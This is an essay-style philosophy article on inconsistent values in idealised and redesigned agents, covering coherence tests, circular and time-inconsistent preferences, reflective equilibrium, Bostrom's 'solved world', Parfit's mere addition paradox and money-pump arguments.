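# Inconsistent values in idealised and redesigned agents

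## What it means for values to be inconsistent

A person's values include judgments about what is good or right, preferences between options, and aims. They are inconsistent when no possible circumstances would make all of the judgments correct, or fulfil all of the preferences and aims. Most people probably have some inconsistency and never find it. They have little time to look, know only some of the consequences of what they want, and cannot change their wants at will. Philosophers, decision theorists and AI researchers have asked whether an agent free of material need, better informed than any human, or able to choose its own desires would try to remove its inconsistencies, and what it would do differently afterwards.

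Nora has a young son. She sincerely believes that she ought to give every child's interests equal weight in all her decisions, and also that she ought to give her son's interests more weight than those of a stranger's child. She thinks of the first belief when she votes or gives to charity, but not when she pays for piano lessons. The two beliefs cannot both be right. If Nora had unlimited money, knew every relevant fact, or could edit her own feelings, would she give one of them up? If so, which one would it be, and would she then live differently?

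### Which clashes count

Much of what people call conflict between their values is not inconsistency, so a precise test is useful. In *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, Fullhart and Martinez (2023) propose that a set of attitudes is coherent if there is at least one logically possible world where every attitude in the set fits the world and the person's psychology is still as described. A belief fits the world if it is true, and an intention fits if the person carries it out. The condition about psychology covers cases where the problem is an attitude the person lacks. For example, someone might intend to officiate at a friend's wedding and believe that she must get ordained to do so, but not intend to get ordained. There are worlds where she officiates and her belief is true, but in all of them she intends to get ordained, so the description no longer fits her.

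Nora fails more simply. She holds contradictory evaluative judgments, and no world makes both of them true.

Circular preferences take a little more explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Jay, who can take one of three jobs. Job A is very stimulating and badly paid, job B is fairly stimulating and decently paid, and job C is dull and very well paid. Jay prefers A to B because the difference in pay is too small to make him give up the more stimulating work, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But the difference in pay between A and C is large enough that he prefers C to A. Each preference sounds sensible, but Fullhart and Martinez treat a preference as including a judgment that one thing is better than another, all things considered. On this view, at least one of Jay's judgments must be false, whichever of the six possible orders from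 best to worst is correct. If A is best and C is worst, for example, he is wrong to put C above A. At least one judgment is also false if some of the jobs are equally good. One could avoid this conclusion by treating preferences as mere inclinations to choose, which include no judgment, but there would still be another job Jay would rather have, whichever one he took.

A person's plans are inconsistent across time if she will predictably overturn them later. Suppose a saver values a future reward at its size divided by one plus the number of days she has to wait. She can have either £50 on day 10 or £100 on day 15. On day 0 the £50 is worth 50/11 to her, about 4.5, and the £100 is worth 100/16, about 6.3, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 9 the figures are 25 and about 14, so she takes the £50. If she instead discounted rewards by a fixed percentage for each day of delay, she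 would still be impatient, but her ranking would never flip. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, experiments suggest that people and other animals often reverse their rankings as the smaller reward gets close. The entry's example is someone who always means to save for retirement but always spends the money first.

Dynamic inconsistency differs from an ordinary change of mood. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* contrasts two people. One decides on Tuesday that even if she buys whisky on Wednesday and feels tempted, she should not drink it before the weekend. On Wednesday she drinks it. The other does not want to swim on Tuesday that day, but goes swimming on Wednesday. Only the drinker is inconsistent, because her decision on Tuesday covered what she would do on Wednesday, while the swimmer's wish on Tuesday was only about Tuesday.

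The saver is less obviously inconsistent than Nora. She never holds two clashing attitudes at the same moment, and Fullhart and Martinez apply their test to a person at a moment. Some philosophers think that incoherence exists only at a moment. The argument for calling her inconsistent anyway is that she ranks the same two outcomes in opposite ways at different times while remaining the same person. She wants a decent old age throughout, and her own choices defeat that aim. This argument wouldn't apply to someone who had changed so much over the years that none of her concerns had lasted.

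Conflict from scarcity can feel the same as conflict from inconsistent values. A guest at a party wants to stay because she is having fun, and wants to leave because she has to get up early. Fullhart and Martinez point out that both desires are instrumental, meaning that she wants each thing as a means to something else. Her final goals, which she wants for their own sake, are having fun and being rested. These are compatible, and a later start tomorrow would give her both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. A clash between instrumental goals therefore often disappears when better means become available. Final goals can clash in a way that better means cannot resolve. For example, a man might want, for its own sake, to be known to everyone in his town, and also want, for its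 own sake, to live there unknown.

In 1980 the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus gave a similar test for moral rules, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*: a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world where people could obey all of them in all circumstances. For example, a defence lawyer must keep her client's secrets and must be candid with the court. These duties collide when a client commits perjury, but they never would in a world of honest clients. The entry rightly remarks that knowing this does not help the lawyer, though by Marcus's test the fault lies in her circumstances and not in her rules.

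Scarcity can still lead to a contradiction, depending on what a person believes about her duties. Suppose that a bystander can save either of two drowning people but not both, and thinks that she ought to save the one and ought to save the other. Suppose she also accepts that anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. Her beliefs then imply both that she ought to save both people and that it is false that she ought to. Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by rejecting one of the two general principles. In the drowning case, most people would sooner restate the duty, so that she ought to save one person or the other. If she only wants both people saved, her values don't need repair, because she only lacks the means to save them both.

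### Options with no ranking

Kay, another character from the entry on dynamic choice, is deciding between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month course in oil painting. Neither seems better to her. They do not seem equally good either, because then adding a seventh day at the beach would make her prefer the holiday, and it does not. Kay's preferences are incomplete, because decision theorists call preferences complete only when, for any two options, the agent regards at least one as at least as good as the other.

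Kay's values are consistent. She prefers seven days at the beach to six and does not rank either holiday against the course, and these attitudes do not contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports that some philosophers think any two options must have a ranking, and that people who see none lack knowledge. If they are right, Kay has missed a fact, but she still has not contradicted herself.

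It is easy to confuse a contradiction between values with a gap in them. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, found that promoting everyone's good and promoting one's own were each coherent principles, but he had no higher principle to decide between them. He called the result an "ultimate and fundamental contradiction" in practical reason. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) observes that calling this lack of a higher principle a contradiction is a sign of how much he cared about coherence. The two principles contradict each other if each is meant to settle what to do, but there is only a gap if each gives a reason and nothing settles how the reasons combine.

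Gaps in a ranking can still cause trouble over a series of choices. John Broome gives the example of Abraham, who cannot rank obeying God against saving Isaac. Abraham sets out to make the sacrifice, which is permissible if neither option is better, and then turns back at the foot of the mountain, which also seems permissible. Yet he would have done better never to set out, because he has damaged his son's trust for nothing. Broome answers that Abraham may change his mind so long as he disowns the earlier decision, and that his condition is puzzling only if he endorses both decisions at once. This seems right, and it means that Abraham can avoid trouble by sticking to a plan, without inventing a ranking. This is disputed, however. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends every axiom of expected utility theory by describing trades that drain money from anyone who violates the axiom,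 while *There are no coherence theorems* holds that such arguments, including the one for completeness, need substantive assumptions that may well be false.

An idealised agent might also want to fill the gaps in its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap. Some can be filled in only one way, which the person would find with more knowledge or reflection. Others can be filled in several ways, and nothing settles which one the person would reach. The third kind cannot be filled at all. For example, a person asked to choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda may have no way to compare the two losses.

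### Four ways to change the agent

An idealised agent is an imagined version of a real agent with specified faults removed, such as ignorance or bad reasoning. A redesigned agent has desires that someone, perhaps the agent itself, has deliberately set or altered. People who write about "what we would want if we were wiser" often make several of these changes at once, but it is better to make them one at a time.

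If Nora had unlimited resources, she could buy piano lessons for her son and every other child in the city. Her two beliefs about how much weight she ought to give her son and the other children would still contradict each other, although she might not notice for years. Jay's circular preferences would probably disappear, because he would stop caring about pay, but circular preferences among three ways to spend an afternoon would remain. The drinker's conflict would also remain, since more money would only buy better whisky.

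More information removes inconsistencies that rest on factual mistakes, and it fills gaps that can be filled in only one way. It may also remove some circular preferences. The entry on preferences notes that real people's circles may come from a lack of knowledge or an inability to tell similar things apart, in which case they prove little about idealised agents. Jay's circle does not seem to be of this kind, because he already knows what each job pays and what the work is like.

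Better reasoning lets an agent notice its contradictions, but it is much less clear that it helps the agent decide how to resolve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* lists as an open question whether the norms of practical reasoning give people any way to criticise their ends, or only their choice of means. Several philosophers, including Michael Smith and Julia Markovits, have tried to define what a person has reason to do as what she would be moved to do if her mind were made coherent. The obvious difficulty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) notes, is that there is usually more than one way to make a mind coherent. Nora could do it by dropping either equality or partiality, so "what Nora would want if she were coherent" may not describe any one set of desires.

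An agent that can change its desires can remove any clash between its aims by deleting one of them. But it has to choose which to delete using the desires it has at the time. Editing desires also doesn't automatically repair judgments. Nora could remove the extra love she feels for her son and still believe that she ought to favour him, which would give her a new problem in addition to the old one.

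### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known procedure for repairing inconsistent judgments comes from Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. In the 1950s, Goodman argued that people justify rules of inductive inference by bringing them into agreement with the particular inferences they accept. They amend a rule if it yields an inference they refuse to draw, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. Rawls applied this idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named the end state reflective equilibrium. A person reaches it when her judgments and principles agree, after she has revised each in light of the other.

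As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, she begins with considered judgments, which are those she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose by the answer. Restricting her to these judgments is already a small idealisation. Rawls would also let her discard judgments she makes with hesitation, but Joseph Raz objected that low confidence is no reason to discard a judgment before reflection has begun. She then looks for general principles that fit her judgments, explain them and extend them to new cases. Where a principle and a judgment disagree, she may change either.

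In the narrow form of the method, Nora matches principles to the judgments she started with and makes only minor changes, which Rawls described as the "smoothing out of certain irregularities". She might settle on the principle that people must weigh all children equally when they act as voters or officials, but may favour their own at home. She keeps both of her old beliefs but limits where each applies, and she can do this without having read any philosophy.

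The wide form is far more demanding. Nora considers rival principles, ideally every one that her judgments might plausibly fit, along with the arguments for and against them and any relevant background theories, from psychology to the nature of persons. She would have to face the utilitarian case against partiality. She would also have to consider Peter Singer's argument that some strong moral reactions are products of human evolution with no moral weight, and ask whether her feeling about her son is one of them. Against these, she would weigh accounts of love and family that make partiality part of a good life. Norman Daniels added the requirement that a background theory have at least some support independent of the judgments in question. If Nora believes a theory of the family only because it lets her favour her son, it gives her no further reason to favour him.

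This process may change her views radically. Even her firmest convictions count only as "provisional fixed points", in Rawls's phrase. He doubted that anyone could complete the process, since there is no end to the principles and arguments one could consider. An agent with unlimited time and memory could get much further than Nora, which is one reason to imagine such agents. Philosophers have also built formal models of the process that are simple enough to run on a computer.

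### Coherent and correct

Making a person's values coherent does not guarantee that the resulting values are good. Her judgments, principles and aims are coherent when they are consistent and support one another. Coherence concerns only how these attitudes fit together, so it leaves open whether any values are correct and, if so, whether hers are among them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality gives the example of Ali, who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot fly. Ali could become consistent by giving up the belief that he is Superman or by concluding that he can fly. In another example from the entry, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist would agree that Ravi has contradicted himself but disagree about which belief he should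 keep.

Critics press the same point against reflective equilibrium. Richard Brandt complained that nobody had shown why a person's initial judgments deserve any credence, however confident she is of them, so the result might be a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave the example of someone whose considered judgments include a duty to kill people at random. Defenders reply that wide reflection exposes such a judgment to every available argument against it. They compare someone who still holds the judgment afterwards to a creationist who follows scientific procedure, and say that a bad result from bad starting points does not discredit the method. This is a fair defence of the method, but it implies that an agent can complete the process and still be terribly wrong. Rawls himself was willing to call reflective equilibrium a kind of psychology, which does not presuppose objective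 moral truths.

If two value judgments contradict each other, at least one is mistaken, whatever the truth about value turns out to be. Removing the contradiction removes this proof of error, but the remaining judgments may still be mistaken.

### Three questions

The first question about any agent with inconsistent values is what, if anything, pushes it to resolve them. In *What is (In)coherence?*, Worsnip argues that the push comes from the attitudes themselves, because part of what makes them incoherent is that anyone fully aware of holding them together would tend to give up at least one. Fullhart and Martinez think that this gets the explanation backwards, and that people revise their attitudes because they realise that the attitudes cannot all fit the world. On both accounts the push depends on awareness, which Nora can avoid for decades. A push might also come from outside, if inconsistency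 leaves the agent worse off.

It is sometimes reasonable to keep inconsistent beliefs. A careful writer believes each claim in her book, and also believes that the book contains an error somewhere. Those beliefs cannot all be true. But if the book makes 300 claims, each independently 99 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 5 per cent, so she would be wrong to stop believing that the book contains an error just to be consistent. Someone with several hundred moral opinions is in much the same position.

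An agent's starting values may not determine how it resolves an inconsistency. Rawls allowed that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of her reflection may affect where she ends up. There is some evidence that it does. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral cases swayed professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. An idealised agent might know about such effects and correct for them, but it would still face Nora's choice between equality and partiality, which does not arise from the order of the questions she was asked.

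Finally, what the agent does differently afterwards depends on how it resolved the inconsistency. If Nora gives up partiality, she can no longer justify the piano lessons while other children go without medicine, and a great deal of her life has to change. If she gives up equality, she lives much as before but needs a new reason for her donations. If she settles on the compromise between public and private life, she may act exactly as before until she is on duty at the hospital with one bed left and two children waiting for it, one of them her son.

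## People with unlimited resources: which conflicts disappear and which remain

Imagining a world without shortages can help show how much of the trouble with people's values comes from them. If the hospital had enough beds, Nora would never have to choose between her son and another child, but her two beliefs would still contradict each other.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines such a world, which he calls a "solved world". Humanity has developed superintelligent AI safely and used it well, so nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, and people can reshape human nature as they please. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom worries less about people losing their jobs than about their private efforts becoming pointless. For example, tiny robots could condition a runner's body while she sleeps, and a machine could edit Greek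 into the brain of someone who would otherwise have to study it.

Even this world has limits. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, discusses two that Bostrom admits. One is positional goods, such as first place in a race, which a person can have only if others do not. The other is control over other people, which only a despot can count on. Schwitzgebel thinks both matter more than Bostrom allows. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in the 1970s that positional goods make up a larger share of what people want as they get richer, and The Economist, in *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, suggests that this may continue in an AI utopia. Schwitzgebel also points out that our descendants would have a finite amount of energy even if they could use nearly all of it in a region expanding at almost the speed of light.

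How solved the world seems also depends on what its people want. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom's utopians could fill their time with great art, games and cups of tea, none of which they need to take from anyone else. A person who wanted honour, victory over her enemies or more descendants than her neighbours would still have to compete.

### What abundance removes

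A set of rules is consistent by Ruth Barcan Marcus's test if people could always obey all of them in some possible world, and a world with unlimited resources is often such a world. There, a government that owes its citizens both schools and hospitals can build enough of each, and a bystander at a river can send a boat to each drowning person. These conflicts came from scarcity, so nobody has to change their values to end them.

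But wealth does not end every conflict that passes the test. The defence lawyer with the perjuring client needs an honest client, and money will not buy her one. Nor will money help a man who has promised a dying friend to keep a secret but has a duty of candour to tell the friend's widow if she asks. He avoids the conflict only if she never asks.

The test is also lenient. The rule that children must obey both parents passes it, because there is a possible world where parents never disagree. This suited Marcus, who was arguing that moral dilemmas are real and that facing one does not prove that a person's principles contradict each other. She thought that guilt could be appropriate even after the best available choice. She also thought that people should arrange their lives so that fewer dilemmas arise, and making everyone rich would help greatly with that.

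Unlimited resources do not remove conflicts over positional goods. If two runners each want to win the same race outright, no world satisfies them both, but neither runner is inconsistent, since there are worlds where she wins. The conflict becomes an inconsistency when one person has both of the conflicting desires. Nora, for example, could want her son to win the city's piano competition and also want no child to lose it, and giving every family a free piano would not let her have both.

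Abundance can also expose an inconsistency that shortage had hidden. Suppose a nurse wants nobody ever to need help and also wants other people to need her help, each for its own sake. No possible world satisfies both wishes. At present people need her help every day, so she may think of the two as a single wish to do good. Once abundance means that nobody needs help, the first wish is satisfied and the second is not, and she discovers that they are separate.

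Bostrom's reply to people like the nurse is "artificial purpose", meaning tasks that people or machines set up to give someone something to do. In one version, which the Astral Codex Ten review describes as a little gimmicky, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb really matters to someone. An arrangement like this would let the nurse be needed again, but only because somebody had agreed to have a need. She would still be giving up one of her two wishes, though with much less harm than bringing back disease would cause.

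The review also discusses Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where the rescue machines do not operate, for climbers who think Everest counts only if they might die. It considers what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice. If she could have predicted that she would call for help, her plan was inconsistent over time, like the saver's plan to wait for the £100. A safe word would save her life, but it would also remove the danger she wanted.

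### Goods that exclude each other

Isaiah Berlin thought no amount of wealth could make all good things compatible. In a 1988 address printed in The New York Review of Books, he called the idea of a perfect whole in which all goods coexist "conceptually incoherent". He came to this view by reading Machiavelli, who admired the proud and forceful citizens of ancient Rome. Machiavelli thought humble people could never build or keep a state like Rome, though he did not condemn Christian humility. Berlin's other examples of conflicting goods include justice and mercy, liberty and equality, and spontaneity and careful planning.

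Some of these conflicts depend on scarcity. Berlin's artist plunges his family into misery to create a masterpiece, but in a solved world the family would be fed anyway. Much of the clash between liberty and equality would also ease, because the strong could grow rich without leaving the weak hungry, although the strong might still want to dominate the weak. Justice and mercy pass Marcus's test, since a judge could honour both in a world without crime. Conflicts between ideals of character, or between ways of living, seem the hardest to remove. With a long enough life, someone could be spontaneous for one century and methodical for the next, but she could not make her whole life both unplanned and carefully planned.

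Berlin's reply to those who promise harmony in a perfect world was that the principles people reconciled there would not be the ones we know by the same names. This is persuasive about pride and humility, since a humility that fitted comfortably with Roman pride would not be humility as we know it. It is less persuasive about mercy, because people in a world without crime could understand what mercy is and have no occasion to show it.

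In cases where Berlin is right, a person can feel the conflict without being mistaken about value. She can correctly judge that a spontaneous life and a planned life are both good, and she is inconsistent only if she aims to have both in full. Berlin denied that when one person's values clash, some must be true and others false. He recommended compromises and trade-offs, and warned that any choice might bring an "irreparable loss".

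Bernard Williams tried to explain why the loss lingers by comparing moral conflicts, in his essay *Ethical consistency*, with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs conflict has reason to think one is false, and once she gives it up she has nothing to miss. Someone who can satisfy only one of two desires may still want the other thing. Williams thought moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire in this respect. One of his cases was Agamemnon, who kills his daughter so that his fleet can sail and has something terrible to regret even if he chose rightly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he held that rationality requires people to see conflicts of belief as ultimately eliminable but does not require them to see ethical conflicts that way.

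Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Agamemnon may regret his daughter's death simply because it is terrible, whether or not he still had a duty to prevent it. On this reading, his regret is evidence that he lost something of value, but not that his values were inconsistent. With more resources, he would not have needed a wind and so would not have had to sacrifice her. But a woman who has chosen the planned life may still miss the other one, and more resources won't help her unless she uses them to remove the feeling.

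Utopians would also face trade-offs without guidance on how to make them. Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty could make up for a lack of meaning. Hammerton objects that this requires an account of how to weigh different sources of value, which the book does not defend. Bostrom acknowledged a related difficulty on the Clearer Thinking podcast, saying it can be hard to conceive of a utopia that would be very attractive even just to oneself. These are gaps in people's values, like Kay's inability to rank the beach against the painting course, and someone could have them without contradicting herself.

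Judgments that one outcome is better than another, all things considered, are more like beliefs. A well-studied contradiction between such judgments is about how many people there should be.

### The mere addition paradox

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In 1984 Derek Parfit published its best-known puzzle, the mere addition paradox. Suppose a number measures how well someone's whole life goes, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad to live, and consider three populations.

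| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 100 and 1 million at 40 | 140 million | 70 |
| B | 2 million people at 75 | 150 million | 75 |

A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off, and another million people whose lives are less good but well worth living. The extra people harm nobody, so A+ does not seem worse than A. B has the same number of people as A+, but its total and average welfare are higher and everyone is equally well off, so B seems better than A+. It follows that B is not worse than A, because if A were better than B, it would also be better than A+, which contradicts the first judgement.

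One option can be worse than another even when a chain of "not worse" comparisons connects them. Kay thinks that six days at the beach is worse than seven, but she does not think that six days is worse than the painting course, or that the course is worse than seven days. Later versions of the paradox avoid this problem by giving the original people a small benefit. If they rise to 101 when the newcomers arrive, A+ seems better than A, not just no worse. The average in A+ is then 70.5, so B still seems better than A+, and therefore better than A.

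The same reasoning applies to B. We can add two million people at 30, give everyone already there a 1 per cent benefit, and then replace this population with four million people, all at about 56. Each round doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare by a quarter, so after *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ million people at 100 × 0.75ⁿ. Seventeen rounds give about 131 billion people at about 0.75, whose lives are barely worth living. Their total welfare is nearly a thousand times A's. If every step was an improvement, this last population is better than A.

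Parfit's repugnant conclusion says that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes his original formulation.

Anyone who rejects this conclusion but finds each step convincing holds four judgments that cannot all be true:

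- It is an improvement to make everyone who already exists slightly better off and add people whose lives are worth living.
- Of two populations of the same size, one with perfect equality and higher average welfare is better than one with inequality and lower average welfare.
- Some population of excellent lives is better than any population of lives barely worth living, however large.
- If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Philosophers call this property transitivity.

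No change in resources makes these judgments compatible, because they already cover every possible population.

### What each way out costs

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) accepts the repugnant conclusion. Huemer argues that people recoil from it because they imagine living in each population themselves, which ignores how many others get to live, and because a million and a billion feel much the same. People are also bad at judging how small amounts add up. A very thin sheet of paper folded in half fifty times would be about 18 million miles thick, and hardly anyone guesses close to that. Huemer has good grounds for distrusting how we picture 131 billion drab lives. But some people object to losing everything that made the lives in A excellent, and that objection doesn't require picturing the larger population.

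The simplest theory that implies the repugnant conclusion is that the population with the most total welfare is best. This theory also has a harsher result, which Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A population of a million people in torment at –100 and a little over 200 million people at 1 has more total welfare than A, a million people with wonderful lives, so the theory ranks it higher. Arrhenius notes that someone could accept the repugnant conclusion and still avoid this one by giving more weight to suffering than to happiness.

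In the version with the small benefit, someone who instead denies that adding the newcomers is an improvement has to overrule everyone who would exist in either population. The original million prefer A+ because they are better off in it, and the newcomers are glad to be alive. Theories that deny the improvement also imply odd results. If the best population is the one with the highest average welfare, adding one person at –10 to A is better than adding a million people at 40, because the one sufferer barely lowers the average, while the million happy people lower it to 70.

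On another theory, adding a life makes things better only if its welfare is above some critical level, say 10, and makes things worse if its welfare is below that level. In the chain from A, the sixth group of newcomers would live at about 9.5, so adding them would no longer be good in itself. But a life at 1 would count as –9 and a life at –100 as –110, so some 12.3 million people with lives slightly worth living would be worse than a million people in torment. Huemer finds this much less plausible than the repugnant conclusion, and he seems right.

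Parfit preferred to protect the best things in life. *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016) defends a strong form of lexical superiority, the view that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh enough of a greater one. Parfit had earlier suggested that losing Mozart's music would be a change for the worse even if it brought people a great net benefit. This conflicts with the judgment in favour of equality, because a more equal population with higher average welfare might have lost the best things. Huemer replies that Haydn is only slightly worse than Mozart, other composers are only slightly worse than Haydn, and so on down to Enya, so it is hard to see where in the series a loss becomes too great for any benefit to make up for it. Parfit's view could also favour letting a few people hear Mozart over feeding millions, and he admitted that it sometimes seemed crazy even to him.

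Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested giving up transitivity, which lets them keep all the other judgments: B is better than A+, A+ is better than A, and the last population in the chain is worse than A. Huemer replies by supposing that four unrelated things form a circle, so that P is better than Q, Q than R, R than S, and S than P. Having P and R together seems better than having Q and S, because P is better than Q and R is better than S. But having Q and S also seems better than having P and R, because Q is better than R and S is better than P. These can't both be true, so someone who denies transitivity must also deny that two unrelated improvements always add up to an improvement.

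Giving up transitivity might not solve the problem. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, rebuilds the paradox from principles about which choices are wrong. Suppose a council must create exactly one of four populations: a million people at 100; a million at 101 with 99 million at 1; 100 million at 3; or 100 million at 4. Creating 100 million people at 3 would be wrong, because the council could create the same number at 4. If that is wrong, it is also wrong to create the unequal population, whose average is 2. If the unequal population is wrong, so is the million at 100, since the unequal population makes a million people better off and adds others with lives worth living. And if it is wrong to create a million excellent lives, it is surely wrong to create 100 million lives at 4 instead. Every option is therefore wrong, and no step assumes that "better than" is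 transitive.

One could accept this result and say that the council faces a genuine dilemma. Arrhenius doubts that it does, because he thinks an acceptable morality must always leave at least one option that is not wrong.

Arrhenius's 2011 theorem replaces the original judgments with five weaker ones. First, if the number of people stays the same, it is better for everyone to be equally well off at a higher level. Second, giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones outweighs a slight loss to one person. Third, keeping one person slightly better off does not justify leaving a large enough number of others far below her. Fourth, for some number of terrible lives, adding them is no better than adding any number of good ones. Fifth, in any situation, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely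 good ones. Arrhenius proves that no transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five, even one that leaves some populations unranked.

The theorem assumes that a finite number of small steps can lead from an excellent life to a barely good one. A believer in lexical superiority can avoid the theorem's conclusion by denying this, but then has to explain where the large step is. More hopefully, Sakamoto (2023) shows that some rankings avoid both the repugnant conclusion and the conclusion that it can be better to add miserable people than happy ones, while satisfying several standard principles of fairness and efficiency. When he strengthens the requirement to avoid these conclusions, he gets impossibility results again. One conflict is with an independence principle, which says roughly that people unaffected by a choice should make no difference to it. Without such a principle, the value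 of having a child today could depend on how many ancient Egyptians there were and how happy they were.

### Choosing a population in a solved world

People today affect the size of the population through millions of separate decisions, and hardly anyone chooses between whole populations. Someone can therefore hold all four judgments for a lifetime without having to act on them together. Utopians who could create any number of people, at any level of welfare, would have to choose between whole populations, because leaving the population as it is would also be a choice.

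People with truly unlimited resources would avoid most of the difficulty. Arrhenius's council would create 100 million people at welfare level 100 and have no reason to rank the other options, although its members would still hold contradictory judgments about them. But as Schwitzgebel points out, energy is finite. If a life at level 100 takes a thousand times as much energy as a life at level 1, the energy that supports a million excellent lives could instead support a billion barely good ones, with ten times the total welfare. Whoever controls the energy has to decide how to divide it, and using all of it for the million excellent lives is one of the options in dispute.

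They could also reach the repugnant conclusion without choosing it. Schwitzgebel argues that a single lineage whose births exceed its deaths will grow exponentially, and he guesses that futures without such competition would be unstable. If the utopians approved each new generation because its members were glad to be alive, and then shared resources equally with them, they could follow the whole chain from A to 131 billion people living at 0.75 in seventeen doublings.

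The four judgments do not determine which one the utopians should drop. Huemer, Parfit and Temkin all knew the same puzzle but resolved it differently. If the utopians agree with Huemer, they should use their spare energy to create people until further additions stop raising total welfare. If they agree with Parfit, they should stop earlier and protect the best lives, even when sharing would greatly benefit other people. If they decide that adding happy people is not always an improvement, they may have to forbid births that would harm nobody. If they give up transitivity, they can endorse every step from A to the 131 billion and still want to go back to A at the end.

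## An agent with circular preferences: does anything push it to repair them?

Someone who endorses every step from population A to the 131 billion, and then wants to go back to A, has circular preferences about populations. Jay's preferences about jobs are also circular. He prefers the stimulating, badly paid job A to the middling job B, B to the dull, well-paid job C, and C to A. The best-known argument for repairing circular preferences is that other people can use them to take the agent's money.

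### The money pump and its repairs

Suppose Jay has job A, and a recruiter charges £1 for each move to another job. Jay prefers C to A by more than £1, so he pays and moves to C. He then pays £1 to move to B, and another £1 to move back to A. He now has the job he started with and £3 less, and the recruiter can begin again. Philosophers call this series of trades a money pump.

Circular preferences can be wasteful even if nobody exploits them. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that self-improving AI systems would try to act roughly as economists say rational agents do. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described someone who prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She keeps driving in circles, using up time and energy without ever becoming better off by her own standards.

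Jay can stop the pump by reversing any one of his three preferences.

| Preference he reverses | New ranking, best first | What he does if he starts with A |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | Pays £2 to reach B by way of C, and stays |
| B over C | C, A, B | Pays £1 to move to C, and stays |
| C over A | A, B, C | Refuses the first move |

Each repair puts a different job first, so consistency alone does not settle which preference Jay should give up. The last repair is the cheapest only because he started with A. If he had started with B, the cheapest repair would have put B first. Someone who always picked the cheapest repair would therefore come to prefer whatever job he already had. Becoming indifferent between A and B would not stop Jay losing money, because the recruiter could move him from B to A for free and still collect £2 on every lap.

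In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a repair would require Jay to give up a real preference, which he may care about more than he cares about £3. This is a reply to defenders of the argument, who often describe consistency as free money. No one can promise Jay that a repair will get him more of what he wants overall, because until he has chosen one, there is no fact about which job he wants most.

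### An agent that sees the trades coming

The simple pump works only if Jay treats each offer as the last he will get. A LessWrong post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that he could look at the whole series first. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version. If Jay knows that exactly three offers are coming, he can reason backwards from the last. He would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave him back in A and £3 poorer. He would rather have C and be £1 poorer, so he refuses the second offer. He therefore accepts only the first, paying £1 for a job he prefers to the one he had.

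But a different series catches an agent with foresight. The recruiter makes these offers in order, and stops as soon as Jay accepts one:

1. Pay £1 and keep job A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

Jay could keep A without paying by refusing all three offers. However, he knows he would accept the third offer, because he prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and paying £1 to keep A. He prefers A to B by more than £1, so he pays. If his preferences are firm enough, he can end up paying over a million dollars in a longer series of the same kind.

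Gustafsson designed the series above so that every choice Jay's reasoning recommends ends the dealings at once. The argument therefore does not need to assume that Jay would still trust his own rationality after making an irrational choice, as it would if the series repeated offers he had refused.

Gustafsson concludes that Jay's preferences are irrational because they make it sensible for him to pay for something he could have kept for free. The payment could be anything Jay cares about, not just money. Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter that such recruiters are rare, because whether someone is rational should not depend on whom they happen to meet.

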